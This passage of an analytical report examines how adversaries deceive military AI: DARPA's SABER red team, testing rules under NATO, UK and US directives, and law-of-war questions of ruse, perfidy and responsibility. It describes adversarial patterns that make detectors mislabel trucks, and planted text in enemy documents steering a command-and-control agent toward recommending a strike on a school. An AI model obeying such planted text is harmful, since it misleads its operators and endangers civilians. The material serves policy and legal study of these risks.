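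SABER is meant to create a model red team, a group that plays the enemy. DARPA's call for proposals, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, covers autonomous systems on the ground and in the air. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) discusses two targets for the planned exercises: a ground vehicle with colour cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team will get different amounts of information about these targets, to show how much an enemy gains from inside knowledge, and it has to consider several sensors at once. The team will include specialists in hacking and in physical disguises.

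This is a much better test than a patch pasted into a photograph, but its progress is hard to judge. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract in February 2026 for techniques and tools, which seems to be the latest public step. As of early December 2026, no results of a SABER attack on a fielded system appear to be public, and DARPA would have good reason to keep them secret. The ground vehicle also belongs to RACER, another DARPA research programme, so an army would learn about a prototype from a test on it, not about a weapon in service.

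Even a good red team needs many trials. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, testers would have to see it fail 299 times in a row, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. The result would apply only to that attack under the test conditions. With real vehicles, a few hundred runs for each combination of pattern, altitude and weather is more than any programme can afford, so testers will have to search in simulation first and save field trials for the worst cases they find.

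### What the rules require

NATO's rules are the most general. In 2021 its members adopted principles of responsible use, which commit them to defining what each AI application is for and testing its safety, security and robustness for that use throughout its life. The members run the tests themselves. Britain's Ministry of Defence turned similar principles into internal rules in November 2024 with Joint Service Publication 936. It requires teams to assess and manage the risks of an AI system from design to retirement, and makes senior officers answerable for the system. Neither document sets a maximum rate of failure under attack.

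American policy is more specific about the enemy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that it does not prohibit weapons that select their own targets, but regulates how the Pentagon develops and tests them. The main text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires developers to test hardware and software in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

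That wording is close to the worst-case loss used above, with $A(x)$ limited to what a real enemy could do. Testing against randomly chosen trucks or last year's paint would not satisfy it. But the directive also gives no pass mark, and what gets tested depends largely on who decides what is practicable. For example, testers who have read the RAND study might leave out painted vehicles as infeasible, while testers who have followed the war in Ukraine would include them.

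The directive also requires new tests after a change to a weapon's software, to check that its safety features still work. Retraining a detector is such a change. The rule is sensible, but testing causes delay when one side repaints its trucks and the other needs a new model within days. Automated tests could shorten the delay, but they would need to include the old attacks as well as the new one.

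The White House ordered a revision in its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which allowed 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026, so the deadline was 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending, and no revised text appears to have come out since. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it. It must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, but it need not tell anyone else. The 2023 version is therefore the latest that outsiders can check.

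The memorandum also covers AI that is not part of a weapon. It requires testing across the national security agencies and gave them 120 days to submit standard testing methods. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", but does not specify what that level should be. The definition therefore covers cases like the striped truck.

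A command-and-control agent may fall between these rules. Just Security notes that it is unclear where software that plans and proposes military actions would fit among the directive's definitions, which describe weapons. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. If the revised directive did so, developers would have to test a planning agent against adaptive enemies, for whom planting text is an obvious tactic. For now, the agent comes under more general requirements, including a Pentagon-wide framework for assessing AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes how Congress ordered that framework, which is to include testing procedures and security requirements.

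*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog. Officials told the GAO that AI projects don't always follow the Pentagon's guidelines closely. The projects the GAO surveyed included systems for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage, which an enemy would try to deceive. The guidelines are broader than Directive 3000.09, so the finding doesn't prove that anyone skipped a required weapons test.

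A Senate committee wants to put the directive's review process into law. Its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would also create a central record of failures and near misses. That would help with induced failures in particular, since a unit whose drones keep missing trucks may not realise that others have the same problem. The draft assigns testing against adaptive enemies to the Pentagon's independent test office, whose funding the Pentagon proposed to cut by two thirds in the same year's budget request.

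## The law of war when a machine is deceived

Under international humanitarian law, the rules for armed conflict, armies may deceive each other in most ways, but they may not kill by pretending to be someone the law protects. Permitted deceptions are called ruses, and the forbidden kind is called perfidy. States wrote these rules for deceptions aimed at people, and lawyers disagree about how they apply when a deception works only on software.

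### Ruses and perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), sets out four conditions for perfidy. The deception must concern a protection that the law of war grants, it must invite the adversary to trust in that protection, the deceiver must intend to betray that trust, and someone must die or be injured as a result. The International Committee of the Red Cross also counts capture, but the United States does not. Damage to property is not enough, so a trick that only brings down a drone does not break this rule.

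Soldiers who approach under a white flag and then open fire commit perfidy. Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, explains in *Perfidy in Cyberspace* that soldiers who raise the flag only to gain time do not break the rule against perfidy, because they hurt nobody. They do break a separate ban on misusing recognised signs such as the white flag and the red cross. That ban is absolute and applies even if the trick fails.

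### A disguised truck, a false ambulance and a diverted weapon

A pattern that stops a detector from recognising a truck is a ruse, whether it is dazzle paint or a computed patch, because it does not present the truck as legally protected. However, the army using the pattern cannot see which label the enemy's detector gives. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024), the main study of how the law treats countermeasures against AI, points out that a pattern might work because the detector labels soldiers as Red Cross staff. An army that doesn't know this lacks the intent that perfidy requires. If it tested the pattern on a captured drone, saw the false label and kept using the pattern, it could no longer claim not to know.

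Suppose a pattern makes a drone's detector label a truck an ambulance, though any person would see a truck. The drone's software spares ambulances, so the drone flies on. If the truck then drives away, nobody has been harmed, so Article 37 does not apply. If the soldiers in the truck instead ambush the drone's crew, the case depends on whether deceiving a detector counts as betraying an adversary's confidence.

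The ban on misusing emblems may not cover a pattern that only a machine reads as an emblem. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, Kwik and Wiese conclude that the ban applies whether the misuse deceives a person or a machine. But the ban requires misuse of an emblem, and a pattern that looks like coloured blocks to every human observer displays no red cross. Price discusses stickers that an autonomous weapon would read as a red cross but people could not perceive, and suggests expanding the ban to cover them, which would be unnecessary if it clearly covered them already.

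The answer may change if the software passes its label to a person. An officer who calls off a strike after seeing an ambulance symbol on a map has formed a false belief, even though they would have recognised the truck from a photograph. Kwik thinks perfidy is easier to argue in such cases. They may also be more common, since a person still authorises most strikes.

When an injected signal steers a weapon onto a civilian building, the legal question is whether the sender has attacked the building. The rule against perfidy does not apply, because the sender has not asked anyone to respect a legal protection. The Oslo Manual of 2020, a non-binding statement by a group of legal experts, holds that people who take control of a weapon become responsible for its use, according to how much control they have and for how long. A sender who chose the building has therefore attacked civilians, which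 may be a war crime. The case is much harder to judge if the sender only wanted the weapon to go somewhere else.

### Can anyone invite a machine's confidence?

Lawyers were debating whether deceiving a machine can violate the law of war before drones could pick their own targets. The Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber warfare, describes a hypothetical attack in which malware posing as software from a medical source gives an enemy commander a heart attack through his pacemaker. Infosec Institute's *Jus in Cyber Bello* quotes the passage, in which most of the experts held that the attacker had betrayed the computer system's confidence and so broken the rule against perfidy. Others held that only a human being's confidence can be betrayed. CCDCOE's *Scenario 15* analyzes a similar attack on an insulin pump and reports the same split.

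Price defends the human-only reading mainly by pointing to the wording of the law. Article 37 protects an adversary from being killed, injured or captured, and nobody can kill or injure an object. It also refers to leading the adversary "to believe" something, and computers do not have beliefs. The American statute on military commissions and the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".

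Price also argues from the purpose of the rule, which is to let enemies trust an offer of surrender so that a war can end before one side has destroyed the other. Armies don't need that kind of trust in their own computers. They may already use the enemy's passwords, though not its uniforms in combat, because each side is responsible for guarding its own codes. A wider rule would also be unworkable in cyberspace, where almost everything is civilian and malware has to blend in.

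The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by White, Kwik and Velenczei, argues against the human-only reading of perfidy, which Kwik had preferred two years earlier. They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian codes. The enemy's software classifies it as medical and holds fire, and the convoy then launches drones that kill the defenders. They argue that the software relied on the signal in the legally relevant sense, because it withheld an otherwise lawful attack as the law requires, and that the intent to betray comes from the people who designed or directed the convoy. They would apply the same reasoning to a computed pattern that contains no recognisable sign, as long as someone designed it to make the software classify a target as protected and then exploited the result.

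They worry mainly about what they call a compliance paradox. The more reliably an army's software spares ambulances, the easier it is to exploit. If the law allowed that exploitation, armies would have a reason to make their software ignore protective signs, which would endanger real ambulances. Price foresaw this objection and admitted another. On the human-only reading, malware in a pacemaker is perfidy if the victim has to tap "accept" to install it, but not if it installs itself.

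The human-only reading fits the wording better, and a criminal court would probably follow it, since the definitions of the crime refer to persons. The wider reading protects ambulances better. One of Price's arguments is also weaker for targeting software than for pacemakers, because a drone programmed to spare ambulances holds fire on account of their protected status, whereas a sender's civilian status does not affect whether a pacemaker accepts an update. Price's proposal to extend the ban on misusing emblems to images that only a machine can read looks like the cleanest solution. It would avoid the question of machine confidence and cover the truck that merely drives away, but not a false "civilian" label, because civilians have no emblem.

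### Who answers for civilian deaths

The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), also by Kwik, builds a scenario around the 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle. An army has such turtles handed out at a market in a town its enemy occupies, and the enemy's automatic guns shoot the people who carry them home. Unless the law settles which side is the attacker, each can blame the other, and both may fail to take the precautions that would have saved the townspeople.

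The attacker has the heavier duties. It must check that its targets are military, take feasible steps to spare civilians, and hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A party that is not attacking does not have to make that comparison, but it must still take constant care to spare civilians. For example, it may not cause a weapon to fire wildly in a crowded street.

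In the *Sunglasses* article, Kwik proposes deciding who is the attacker by what the deceiver wanted or could foresee.

| What the deceiver wants the enemy's weapon to do | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|
| Fire on its own side | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste its fire on anything else | Yes, if death or damage is foreseeable |
| Make errors of any kind | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |
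| Overlook the deceiver's forces | Usually not |

Under the Oslo Manual, a deceiver who foresees indiscriminate fire but does not intend it may breach only the general duties of care. Kwik would go further and impose an attacker's duties on such a deceiver, because the side that fields the weapon often cannot detect a hidden pattern before the weapon fires.

William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer whose earlier work Kwik draws on, replied in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026). He sees a strong argument for calling defenders the attackers if they take complete control of a weapon and use it to do harm. Deflecting a weapon without choosing a new target is hard to call an attack, since the violence still comes from the side that fired it. Boothby leaves open the many cases in between.

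Corn (2026) warns in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* that if corrupting an enemy's decisions counted as controlling its weapons, the enemy might escape its own duty to take precautions. Kwik's proposal largely avoids this problem, because one side's breach never releases the other from its obligations. Even when the deceiver is the attacker, the deployer (the side that fields the system) must keep checking that the system is reliable.

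Boothby's point about deflection is harder to answer. Kwik's historical example of making an enemy waste its fire is the false intelligence Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led the Germans to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Taken literally, the foreseeability test could make Britain the attacker of its own suburbs. Ukraine's jamming over Kyiv raises the same problem, since its operators could foresee that drones without navigation would hit something else in the city. It seems right to demand care from the defenders, for instance by jamming over open country where they can, but not to call them the attackers. Kwik's reason for shifting responsibility is also weaker here, because anyone who sends drones against a defended city should expect jamming, whereas a hidden pattern may be impossible to foresee.

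The deployer's duties begin before the weapon is launched. According to Kwik, a side that releases badly compromised systems could be responsible for an indiscriminate attack. Kwik limits the deployer's responsibility to deceptions it can foresee and identify. That limit is fair, but it excuses less than it once did, because after years of published attacks an army should assume that some pattern will defeat its detector, even though it may not know which one. It can keep the weapon away from places where a false detection would kill civilians, or require confirmation from a person or a second sensor. It should also keep detailed records, because the deployer is often the only party able to examine the system after a disaster.

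Planted text makes responsibility harder to assign because a person usually makes the final decision. If a command-and-control agent reads planted text in an enemy document and recommends bombing a school, and an operator follows the advice, the text is not the immediate cause of the deaths. Kwik suggests asking whether the operator acted reasonably in doing so, and whether the deceiver could foresee that the operator would follow the advice. An officer who relied only on the agent's summary would have a weak defence, since planted text can also distort the summary.

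### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* warns that AI systems are particularly vulnerable to failure in adversarial environments. The ICRC is developing a digital version of its emblem, based on cryptographic certificates. Kwik and Wiese consider it extremely unlikely that autonomous cyber defences would forge it. If a drone could check such a certificate, a truck would need more than a painted pattern to pass for an ambulance. But the drone would also have to spare ambulances without a certificate, and an enemy could still imitate those.

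The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 its expert group agreed on guiding principles, including one that states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. This principle is not binding and sets no standard for how reliable a weapon must be under attack.

At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 20 November 2026, the convention's 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The expert group will continue drafting rules until 2028 and will recommend whether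 they should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026).
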